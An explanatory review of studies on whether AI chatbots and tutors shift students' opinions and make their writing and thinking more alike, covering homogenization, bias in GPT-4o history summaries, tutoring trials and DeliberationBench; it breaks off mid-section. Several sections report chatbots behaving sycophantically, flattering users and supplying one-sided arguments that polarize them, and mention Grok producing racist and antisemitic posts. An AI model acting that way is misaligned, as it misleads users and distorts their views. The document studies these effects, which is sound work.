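# Evidence that AI tutors and chatbots shift students' opinions and make their thinking more alike

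## What it means for a chatbot to shift opinions or make students think alike

A chatbot is a program that uses a language model to answer people in conversation. Students use chatbots to look things up, draft and polish essays, and get explanations. An AI tutor is a chatbot that explains and coaches instead of just giving answers, whether a company set it up that way or the student uses it that way. Most of this use relies on a few language models, and researchers worry about two effects on users. One is opinion shift, a change in a person's stated view that an experiment can attribute to the AI. The other is convergence, in which people's texts, ideas or opinions become more alike; many papers call it homogenization.

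Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) make the broadest version of the claim in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They argue that using the same models narrows people's language, perspective and reasoning. Language here means the habits of style that usually reveal something about a writer's age, background or personality. Perspective covers values, stances and ways of framing an issue. Reasoning is how people approach a problem. For example, Menominee children, who are Native American, often group animals by shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. They also describe a loop in which people pick up common patterns from model output, write more like the models, and so supply the training text for later ones.

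Sourati and colleagues base their argument on other studies and report no new experiment. Some of those studies test only the model, with no students or other people using it. In one, researchers gave GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, questionnaires on values and morals 1,000 times, and its answers varied much less than those of people from different cultures. Other studies look at what people write with AI help, and fewer look at what people think afterwards. The evidence is therefore weaker for effects on people's writing than for sameness in the model's own output, and weakest for effects on their thinking. On the long-term effects of relying on these models, Sourati and colleagues concede that "we lack longitudinal studies", meaning studies that follow the same people over time. They also grant that some standardization is useful, since it eases coordination and can reduce bias against speakers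 of nonstandard dialects.

### Why many students can get much the same answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far, then the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training on an enormous body of text, so continuations that are common there get high probabilities. Developers then train the model further on human ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), which makes the kinds of answers raters liked more probable. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that this stage reduces variety of style and expression.

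Suppose everyone in a year group asks a chatbot whether schools should ban phones, and each answer begins "The main concern is". For the next word, the model gives "distraction" a probability of 60%, "bullying" 25% and "safety" 15% (these figures are invented). About six in ten students then read an answer that leads with distraction and elaborates on it. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours the most likely token. At a temperature of 1, it uses the probabilities as they stand. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to add up to one, which raises the share for "distraction" to 81%. Raising the temperature lowers that share, but Sourati and colleagues report that AI-written essays stay alike even when researchers adjust this setting or ask the model to write as different people.

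*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) found that chatbots gave different people similar replies even when the people wrote quite different messages. In the experiment, 150 U.S. adults discussed a stranger's dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while 50 others read a fixed AI-written text. Replies from the same model to different people about the same dilemma had an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the people's own messages. Part of that gap probably arose because every conversation opened with the same scripted question.

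Students who use the same chatbot can still get different answers, because they phrase questions differently, paste in their own drafts, and can ask it to argue the opposite case. A shared model could make their thinking more alike on a scale that a shared textbook might also reach, but it takes evidence to show whether this happens.

### Latent bias, prompted bias and sycophancy

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes latent bias, a slant that the prompt didn't ask for, from prompted bias, a slant that someone instructed the model to take. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarize two episodes of U.S. history, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968. When told only to write as a historian and teacher, the model showed latent bias, producing summaries that were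 accurate but liberal in their framing. For other versions, the researchers created prompted bias by seeding the model with liberal or conservative opinions. A student who asks for a summary for homework would get the latent kind and probably have trouble spotting it, since checking the facts would turn up no errors.

Latent and prompted bias are hard to tell apart when a company writes instructions that users never see. Shu and colleagues mention Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which produced racist and antisemitic posts after a change in its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. They discuss the case under latent bias because no user asked for the slant, but it fits the definition of prompted bias at least as well because someone wrote the instruction.

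Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever the user already thinks, so it doesn't favor one side of an issue. A sycophantic chatbot will support a student who writes that school uniforms are oppressive and also a classmate who writes that they put everyone on an equal footing. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. The models also took the poster's side in 51% of cases where members of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A chatbot can even flatter users by contradicting them, as when a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and it replies "You did what's right for you".

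Unlike a shared slant, sycophancy should make students' opinions less alike. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 participants in which short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed with the user made them less so. If people on both sides of a question become more extreme, they end up further apart.

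### A moved average and a narrower spread

Suppose five students rate a policy from 1 to 7 and answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Their mean is 4. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2. Then they all use a chatbot and rate the policy again.

| What the students do | New ratings | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody moves | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 2 |
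| Everyone moves up by 0.5 | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 4 | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 5 | 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Everyone moves away from 4 by half their distance from it | 1, 2.5, 4, 5.5, 7 | 4 | 4.5 |

A researcher who looks only at averages cannot tell a class that moves up together from one that gathers around 5, and will see no effect in a class that gathers around 4. A slanted chatbot could plausibly cause a uniform rise if it nudges everyone equally, or a gathering around 5 if it draws people towards that position, in which case the student who began at 6 comes down. Sycophancy would look more like the last line of the table.

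Average opinion can shift without people's opinions becoming more alike, as happened in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026). The study recruited 4,088 U.S. adults, most of whom discussed policy proposals with one of six models and rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after. Average ratings moved, and their spread, measured by the standard deviation, rose by about 0.1. That rise was not clearly larger than the change among people who had only chatted about travel (p = 0.07, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about seven times in a hundred). This result is too weak to show that chatbots polarize people, but it shows no sign of convergence either.

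### How researchers measure each outcome

Researchers usually measure opinion shift with a rating scale that participants fill in before and after using the chatbot. People's answers drift between two sittings anyway, so the change has to be compared with the change in another group. Rahman and colleagues subtracted the change in the group that read the fixed text from the change in each chatbot group. Their scale measured how much weight people gave to personal aims such as success and independence relative to other people and tradition. This score rose 0.43 points more in the ChatGPT group than among the readers. Since the readers had also seen AI-written text, the 0.43 points are what conversation added to reading, and the effect of encountering AI at all could be larger or smaller. Shu and colleagues used a simpler design in which they asked 1,912 U.S. participants for their opinions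 only after reading and compared the groups, relying on random assignment to make the groups alike at the start.

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert results into an effect size, usually Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Readers of GPT-4o's default summaries scored 0.1 point more liberal on a five-point scale than readers of Wikipedia, a difference Shu and colleagues report as d = 0.14. If opinions follow a bell curve and one reader is picked at random from each group, the one who read the AI summary will be the more liberal of the two about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the summaries made no difference. At d = 0.8, the figure would be about 71%.

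Dividing by the spread can make convergence look like a stronger opinion shift. When the five students all move up by 0.5, d is about 0.35. When they gather around 5, the mean also rises by 0.5, but the spread afterwards is narrower, so d is about 0.45. Rahman and colleagues avoid this with a variant called Glass's d, dividing by the spread from before anyone had used a chatbot. They get 0.37 to 0.51 for their three models.

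For texts, the standard measure of convergence is semantic similarity, a number for how close two texts are in meaning. A program turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of texts *a* and *b* is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

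The similarity of a set of essays is the average similarity of all its pairs, so for five essays it is the average over ten pairs. This average means little by itself, because essays on the same question resemble each other whoever writes them, and different programs for measuring similarity produce different values. The effect of AI is better judged by the difference between the average for essays written with it and the average for comparable essays written without it.

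Semantic similarity can miss changes in style. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on a later study that Sourati led, variation in writing complexity across authors fell by 21 to 50% when three older models rewrote their texts. Yet 87% of the rewrites scored above 0.95 for similarity to their originals, so the rewriting mostly preserved the writers' meanings while making their styles more alike.

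Another approach is to score each text on several features and compare the variances. For *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays under three prompts, then had GPT-5 score the originals and rewrites from 1 to 5. When the prompt simply asked for an improved essay, the rewrites became more alike in cohesion (how well the parts connect), with the standard deviation falling from 0.47 to 0.22, a 78% drop in variance. But the same rewrites became less alike in the number and integration of viewpoints, where the variance rose by about 30%. The cohesion result is somewhat uncertain, because an automatic grader that gives nearly every tidy essay a 4 would produce much the same drop.

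Convergence is also harder to detect than a shift in the average. Rahman and colleagues, who had only 50 people per group, point out that a sample large enough to reveal a shift in the average can still be too small to reveal a change in spread. Convergence could therefore exist even if a study of that size doesn't find it.

### What students submit and what they believe

Inoshita and colleagues measured essays that a model had rewritten. Their paper's title refers to student thinking, but no students took part in the experiment, and those who wrote the original essays may never have seen the rewritten versions. This is an extreme case of a common gap between what students write and what they think. A student can hand in a chatbot's paragraph without believing it or reading it closely, or can change their mind while talking to a chatbot and then write an essay that uses none of its wording.

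Writing out an argument could still help a person adopt it because, as Rahman and colleagues note, people infer their own attitudes partly from what they do. Sourati and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with a slanted assistant later gave survey answers closer to the assistant's side. The survey was needed to detect this shift, since the text they wrote with the assistant could not show what they believed.

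Rahman and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence from the same people. The advice that participants wrote resembled their own conversation with the chatbot more than someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, so they had taken something from it. But different participants took different things, and their advice did not become detectably more alike. The shift in their values had largely disappeared by the next task.

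### Five questions for any study

1. **Who took part?** Most opinion experiments tested adults, often recruited through paid survey sites. A fifteen-year-old who is still forming a view on a subject may be easier to move, or may pay less attention.
2. **How long was the exposure?** Rahman and colleagues capped conversations at ten minutes. A student may use the same chatbot for years, on every subject.
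3. **What was the comparison?** The alternative might be Wikipedia, a fixed AI text, a chat about travel or no help at all, and each of these isolates a different effect.
4. **What was measured?** It could be a rating, a submitted text or a set of scores from another model, and the researchers may have looked at the average, the spread or both.
5. **When was it measured again?** Persistence is the share of an immediate effect that is still measurable at a later follow-up. A shift of 0.4 points that has shrunk to 0.1 a month later has a persistence of 25%, and a study that stops at the first measurement leaves it unknown.

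## What trials of AI tutors have measured

Randomized trials of AI tutors are closer to ordinary schooling than most opinion experiments are, because the participants are pupils or university students and the chatbot is there to teach them. Researchers run these trials to find out whether students learn more, so they usually score a test that students take without AI. As of December 2026, no published trial of an AI tutor appears to have recorded students' values or political views. One trial compared how similar students' essays were and found no convergence.

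*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), which reports that trial, also lists 14 other trials with students, in subjects from mathematics to medicine. All 14 ended in an unassisted test of knowledge or skill. Contractor and Reyes included only trials with such a test, so their list can't prove that nobody has measured opinions, but it shows what the field usually records. In one of the 14, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had 839 Turkish high school students practise mathematics with GPT-4, with a version of GPT-4 that withheld answers, or without AI. On the exam afterwards, students who had used plain GPT-4 scored 0.19 standard deviations (read like Cohen's d) below those who had practised without AI.

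In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students prepare for a microeconomics exam, some of them with an AI tutor, and measured their exam marks. Studying economics could plausibly change what a student thinks about rent control, but the exam wasn't designed to measure that. *AI Tutors in Higher Education* reports a semester-long trial with about 450 undergraduates that measured grades as well as interest, engagement and confidence in one's own ability. The last three are attitudes to studying, which could change without any change in a student's political or ethical views.

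A two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning site Khan Academy, in remedial mathematics sessions. The outcome reported in *One Click Away*, the paper on the trial, is mathematics achievement, which rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The trial was long enough to look for slow changes in opinion. However, students rarely used the tutor when they had the option, according to the education news outlet Chalkbeat, so the researchers might have found little change in opinion even if they had asked about it.

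*Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a tutoring trial on a matter of opinion. The researchers asked 65 secondary-school students in Switzerland, aged 17 on average, to write an essay on whether using AI changes what it means to learn. Each student wrote a first draft alone, then revised it while talking to one of two chatbots. One diagnosed weaknesses in the argument and asked questions about them, and the other gave general tutoring. Both were instructed not to supply answers or essay text. Students with the questioning chatbot devoted a larger share of their messages to ideas (56% against 44%). Across both groups, about 40% of students improved their essay scores.

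The research questions in that study are about how students worked and how good their essays were, not which side they took. Someone could still compare the positions in the first and final drafts. But every student had a chatbot, and some would probably have changed their minds after an hour of rethinking anyway, so the comparison could only show whether one chatbot moved students more than the other.

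The first data on pupils' political views may come from civics lessons. Macdonald (2026) reports for the University of Toronto that political scientists plan to use a voting-advice chatbot in Canadian high schools. They designed the chatbot to be neutral, so its use there could test only for unintended influence.

### A trial that compared students' essays

Contractor and Reyes recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States for two supervised sessions about a week apart. They gave each student one of three technical topics (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and a short introductory text on it. Students then had up to 35 minutes to study the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. About half of them could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open, running the ordinary GPT-4o model with no special tutoring instructions. The others could search the web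 and use Wikipedia, but not AI. Everyone then took a short test without help. In the second session, all students took another test and wrote an essay on a different question about the same topic, without AI or any other resource.

Students with access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on the first test and 0.21 higher a week later. Both gains are uncertain, because the later one has a p-value of 0.07 and cheating may have inflated the first. Students in the AI group more often admitted to using forbidden help on the first test, and the gain falls to 0.15 when Contractor and Reyes exclude everyone who admitted it. Graders also rated the AI group's essays higher, by 0.34 standard deviations in the first session and 0.24 in the second.

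The first essays clearly contained AI-written text. A commercial detector classified 6.6% of the control group's text as AI-written, and access to AI raised that share by 22 percentage points. The difference disappeared in the second session, as expected, since nobody had AI then.

The researchers measured how semantically similar each essay was to the other essays on the same question from the same group, about 17 per essay. The average similarity was 0.788 in the control group and 0.003 higher in the AI group. A week later, the difference was 0.000.

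The standard error of the first difference is 0.007, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.011 to +0.017. Essays on the same question had an average similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for essays on the same topic but a different question. The top of the interval is about a quarter of that 0.07 gap, so allowing AI did not make this group's essays much more alike, though it could have made them slightly more alike. The interval for the second session is wider, about 0.031 either way, or nearly half of the gap. Both intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the standard errors treat students as independent even though each pair of essays counts towards two students' averages.

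### Why the essays did not converge

Several experiments on writing and brainstorming have found that AI help makes people's work more alike. Contractor and Reyes suggest that their result differs because essay questions are open-ended, whereas other tasks have a correct answer or lead people to the same AI suggestions. This explanation isn't very convincing, because brainstorming is at least as open-ended as these essays, and one of the carbon capture questions named the three barriers that students should discuss.

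Students' partial use of AI seems a better explanation for the null result. A research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted students by how they had used it. Only 27 of the 107 students in the AI group had ChatGPT do some of the work for them, and 32 didn't use the account at all. If AI-written text makes essays alike, the effect should be strongest in pairs where both essays contain a lot of it. Such pairs made up only about 6% of the pairs in the AI group, assuming those 27 students were spread evenly over the questions. Even if those pairs had been 0.1 more alike, which is more than the difference between two questions, the group's average would have risen by only 0.006. The null result is therefore much more informative about a class in which students may use AI as they like than about one in which everyone lets it write.

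The topics and the shared reading probably mattered too. Most students knew little about these factual topics, and all students on a topic started from the same text. Even without AI, their essays resembled that text (0.81) slightly more than they resembled each other. When students already draw on one shared source, adding a second may not make their essays much more alike.

The similarity score could also miss students reaching the same judgement, which is the kind of convergence that matters most for opinions. Some questions asked for a judgement, such as which of CRISPR's technical challenges to address first. Two essays that discuss the same challenges but choose different ones would probably still get similar vectors. In one logged conversation, which Contractor and Reyes give as an example of a student using AI as an explainer, a student asked ChatGPT this question almost word for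 word. The reply contained an argument for choosing off-target effects, meaning edits in the wrong place. If many students asked the same thing, their essays could differ in wording and still reach the same verdict. Counting how many students chose each challenge in the existing essays would test this directly.

### Students who asked for explanations and students who had AI write

The table shows how students did depending on what they used ChatGPT for. Apart from the first two columns of figures, the numbers are differences from the control group, measured in standard deviations.

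| Use of ChatGPT | Students | Text flagged as AI-written | First test | First essay | Test a week later | Essay a week later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations and feedback only | 46 | 21% | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Both | 20 | 57% | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Doing the work only | 7 | 86% | +0.29 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in much better essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. Those who used it for explanations wrote ordinary first essays and seem to have kept some of what they learned. However, the last row includes only seven students, and they chose to use AI that way, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. The sorting is also uncertain, because when Contractor and Reyes had a language model classify the same conversations, it put 18 students in that row.

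If the pattern holds, AI-text detectors would be a poor way to measure AI's influence on students' thinking. The students whose essays contained the most AI text may have been influenced the least, while those who asked for explanations wrote mostly in their own words.

Contractor and Reyes did record one set of opinions, about AI itself. At the end, students estimated how much access to AI had changed, or would have changed, their score on the last test. Students without access estimated a gain of 25.5 percentage points, while those with access estimated 3.0, close to the measured effect of 3.9. So access to a chatbot apparently lowered students' opinion of how much it helps. Because access was randomly assigned, this shift can be attributed to it, but the shift probably came from trying ChatGPT and not from anything it told them.

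### What a mathematics trial can reveal about opinions

The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested an AI tutor with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. LearnLM is a Google model with extra training for teaching, and Eedi is an online mathematics platform. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help, which was a prewritten hint for 91 pupils and a text chat for the other 74. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them.

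A human tutor read each message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before it reached the pupil. The tutors sent 74% of 3,617 drafts unchanged. Many of their edits slowed or shortened the model's questioning because pupils were getting frustrated. The trial thus compared human tutors working alone with human tutors who had an AI drafting their messages.

In the trial's main result, pupils answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time after a LearnLM chat, 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. The difference of 5.5 percentage points between the two kinds of chat has a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4. LearnLM was therefore probably better than the human tutor alone, but it could have been no better or slightly worse.

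All three learning outcomes in this trial measured whether pupils answered correctly. The results show that pupils take up what an AI tutor explains, since 93% corrected their mistake straight after a LearnLM chat. But the explanations were almost always right, and pupils could check them by working through the problem. Accepting a correct explanation of one's own mistake is quite different from deferring to a chatbot on a contested question. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, readers' opinions moved slightly after they read history summaries that presented accurate facts in a liberal framing. It's hard to see what the equivalent of that framing would be in a multiple-choice question with one right answer.

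The researchers didn't look for an effect on opinions, and two features of the design would have hidden one. The supervising tutors could delete any slanted remark before a pupil saw it. The LearnLM Team point out that they couldn't isolate effects that build up over weeks of using one tutor, because the same pupils alternated between human and AI chats. They also write that their results are limited evidence about subjects that depend more on interpretation, such as history and literature.

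Convergence is also hard to interpret in mathematics, because a teacher wants the whole class to reach the right answer. A trial could instead record whether pupils come to use the same methods or think of mathematics as the same few kinds of task. There is some reason to check this, because Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* that mathematics problems written by six models were 41 to 112% higher in semantic similarity than problems from a U.S. curriculum. The models' feedback on student essays was 27 to 50% higher in similarity than comments by 61 teachers.

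No students took part in that study, so it can't show whether uniform teaching material makes students think alike. The comparison with 61 teachers also needs care, because a pupil normally gets feedback from one teacher at a time, and that teacher has habits too. Any loss of variety would therefore be easier to see across many schools using the same model than within one classroom.

### When students think the tutor is human

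An AI tutor's influence on opinions may depend on whether students treat it like a teacher. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) tested the effect of labelling a tutor as human or AI. They told 27 introductory computer science students, aged 18 or 19, that they would have one text-chat session with a human tutor and one with an AI, but the same researcher tutored them both times. The students practised describing short pieces of Python code in plain English, then rated each tutor.

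Students' median rating of how competent they felt was 10 out of 12 with either tutor. Median ratings were higher with the "human" for how connected students felt to the tutor (19 against 16 out of 24), support for their independence (29 against 27 out of 36) and enjoyment (11 against 10 out of 12). None of these differences was statistically significant after Vu and colleagues corrected for testing four measures, though the difference in connection came fairly close (p = 0.038, against a corrected threshold of 0.0125). With 27 participants, a moderate difference could easily have failed to reach significance.

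In interviews, 13 students remarked that the feedback was similar. Eleven questioned whether an AI could care about them or connect with them. Some found its praise or its "haha" artificial, while others found the encouragement motivating. Five felt more pressure with the human, and one of them said that an AI wouldn't judge their mistakes. These answers suggest that students may take instruction similarly from either source but respond differently to warmth from an AI than to warmth from a person. If so, flattery might work less well from an AI tutor. But students who feel less judged might be more willing to share a half-formed opinion with it.

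Vu and colleagues did not check whether the students believed the labels, and several students said that the supposed human behaved like an AI. Such doubts would have shrunk any effect of the labels. For the first ten participants, the tutor also knew which role to play. The students were describing code, where answers can be tested. The label might have mattered more if they had been interpreting a poem or a war, because they would have had to rely more on the tutor's judgement.

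## Experiments with chatbots that were not asked to persuade

The tutoring trials do not show what students come to think about a subject. A few experiments have measured adults' opinions after they read a chatbot's account of an issue or discussed it with one, as a student might for homework. The most relevant conditions are those in which nobody told the chatbot to take a side.

### Reading about a strike and a student protest

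Shu and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles homework. They had 1,912 U.S. adults read about the Seattle strike, which involved 65,000 workers, and the student protests that led many universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Each person read both accounts in the same version, either Wikipedia's or one of three written by GPT-4o (default, liberal or conservative). After each text, participants gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

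| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (d) | Groups with a significant difference when analysed separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 | None |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 | Liberals, moderates and conservatives |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 | Conservatives |

The default summaries shifted opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones did. That is a lot for a slant nobody requested, though the shift was only 2.5% of the scale's range.

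The result for the default text is also fragile. With roughly 480 readers per version, a difference of 0.1 is only a little over twice its standard error. Separate estimates for liberals, moderates and conservatives are less precise, so a real effect of that size could easily fail to reach significance in all three groups. But Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. It found moderate evidence of no effect in all three groups, which is hard to reconcile with the overall result. If the default text had no effect in any group, the overall difference must have come from chance, for example because slightly more liberals were assigned to read the default text than the Wikipedia text.

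The evidence is firmer for the liberal framing, because it shifted opinions in all three groups by similar amounts (0.18 to 0.21 points). An accurate text can therefore shift opinions through its framing, but it is less certain that GPT-4o's default framing did so.

Although the sample was large, everyone in a group read the same two texts, so the result may not generalize to other texts. GPT-4o did produce liberal framing for many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, even without the instruction to write as a historian and teacher. This suggests the slant is widespread, but nobody tested those other summaries on readers. Every participant read something, so the gap between the AI and Wikipedia groups could mean that the AI text moved readers to the left, that Wikipedia moved them to the right, or both. A student's alternative to AI might be a textbook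 with a different slant from either. Nobody followed up with the readers, so the shift could have vanished by the next day.

AI summaries may also teach readers more than Wikipedia does. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested how many facts people remembered. They appear to have used the same experiment, since the events, the four versions and the number of participants all match. Readers of the default AI summaries scored higher than Wikipedia readers on three multiple-choice questions about each event (d = 0.48). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who read the AI summaries would score higher about 63% of the time, ignoring ties. The slanted summaries also raised scores, and knowing that an AI had written the text made no clear difference. The AI summaries had shorter sentences and were easier to read, which may explain the higher scores.

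A smaller study in the same paper, with 193 U.S. adults, found that the AI had an equally large advantage over a blog post by experts. This study's design favored the AI more, because the researchers had given ChatGPT the test questions and told it to cover the answers. The larger study used only questions whose answers appeared in every version of the text.

A pupil who revises from such summaries might therefore do better on a quiz and also become slightly more liberal. A teacher who saw only the quiz results would have a reason to recommend the summaries and no way to notice the slant. The two effects could be connected, since a reader who takes in more of a text may also take in more of its framing. A simple first test would be to check whether the people who remembered most also shifted most.

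### When a change of opinion is a good sign

A student who learns how ranked-choice voting works may come to like it more or less, so a study that counts every opinion shift as harm would penalize a chatbot for explaining things well. Hewitt and colleagues designed DeliberationBench to address this problem by comparing chatbots with deliberative polls. In these polls, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, then survey them again. If people who talk to a chatbot shift their opinions in the same direction as the poll participants, Hewitt and colleagues take that as preliminary evidence that the chatbot's influence is healthy.

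One experiment used 65 proposals from four U.S. polls held between 2019 and 2023. Half of the twelve topics concerned how chatbots should behave, and the rest covered voting, energy, taxes and benefits. Three quarters of the 4,088 adults discussed a topic with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1, and the others chatted about travel. The models' only instruction in the policy discussions was not to reveal their name or maker. Conversations lasted about ten minutes.

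Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it after the chatbot conversations. This held for the national policy questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01), but the travel group showed no such pattern. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the national questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. These averages measure the size of the changes regardless of direction and include the drift that occurs between any two sittings, so they overstate how far the chatbots moved people.

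The six models had similar effects. If that holds up, pupils who use different chatbots would be pushed in much the same direction as pupils who share one. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could have detected only large differences between models.

This benchmark is open to doubt. Organizers choose the briefing materials, and models train on much of the same expert writing, so a match could reflect a shared slant. Polls also go out of date, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, and a chatbot with newer facts might be right to move people the other way. The data are all American.

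A deeper objection is that deliberative polls have authority because participants change their minds after hearing from people who disagree with them and getting to question experts on both sides. A chatbot that produces the same average shift hasn't given its user that experience. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the mechanisms may differ and advise against training models to match the polls.

The spread of opinions supports this objection. The polls reduced the standard deviation of opinions by 0.13 and the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the chatbot conversations reduced neither. A match in average shifts can therefore help rule out a gross bias, but it is a poor guide to whether students would end up thinking alike. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference between the polls and the chatbots, though they didn't test this.

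### A spoken conversation about feminism

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied both influence and sycophancy in *The AI's Poker Face*. They asked 616 UK adults, aged 46 on average, to rate feminism from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded a short statement of their own views.

In the non-directive condition, the model was given a topic but no position to argue for. People in this condition were still 0.37 points closer to "not far enough" than the control group (p = 0.011). That is more than a third of the 0.96-point shift in a group whose chatbot was instructed to maintain that position.

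People who thought feminism had gone too far moved the most, which suggests some convergence. The regression estimates imply that two people who started ten points apart would be about nine points apart after the non-directive conversation, but still about ten apart in the control group. Part of this convergence is probably because people who started near 0 had little room to move lower. Social pressure may also have contributed if people felt that one answer was more respectable after talking about feminism aloud. The study covers one topic and a model that OpenAI has since retired, and it measured opinions only right after the conversation.

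Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the transcripts and classified 98% of the non-directive conversations as sycophantic. The definition was broad, and included disagreeing so gently that the user's view went unchallenged. Yet people on average moved in one direction, rather than each moving further towards their own side. So a chatbot can praise what users say and still bring them closer to the position its arguments favor.

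Frantzi and colleagues found no association between sycophancy and opinion change, but this is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect on opinions. Only about three non-directive conversations were free of sycophancy, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the groups whose chatbots had a stance to defend. Even with those groups included, the estimate could be off by half a point either way, which is more than the non-directive chatbots' effect on opinions. Users did find the sycophantic conversations more pleasant and more persuasive.

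### Why a flattering chatbot would push students apart

Suppose Ana thinks it 60% likely that abolishing homework would help pupils, and Ben thinks it 40% likely. Each asks a sycophantic chatbot and gets three arguments for the side they already favor. If they both treat an argument as twice as likely to turn up when its side is right, each argument doubles the odds they give that side. Ana's odds rise from 1.5 to 12, or 92%. By the same arithmetic, Ben's estimate drops to 8%. They started 20 percentage points apart and are now 84 apart, even if every argument was accurate. They were wrong to treat the arguments as a fair sample, because the chatbot would have found three for either side.

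A chatbot with a fixed slant has the opposite effect. If it gives Ana and Ben the same three arguments for abolishing homework, Ana goes to 92% and Ben to 84%, so the gap shrinks to 8 points. A real chatbot may have both effects to some degree.

Experiments with deliberately sycophantic chatbots support the idea that sycophancy makes opinions more polarized. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, the chatbots' one-sided choice of facts made attitudes more extreme, while their validation only made the chats more enjoyable. Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, so students might not notice the bias. Cheng and colleagues found that a single exchange with a sycophantic model made people more convinced they were right in a personal conflict.

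Ordinary chatbots are less sycophantic than the ones in these experiments and may not have this effect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the political experiments found no effect from standard models. They also note that Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic chatbots with ones designed to be the opposite, so the comparison can't show how either kind affects people relative to using no AI.

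Their own experiment included that comparison. Each of the 1,510 U.S. adults made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest, or whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or first spent about three minutes with a chatbot designed to be as agreeable as consumer chatbots. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning.

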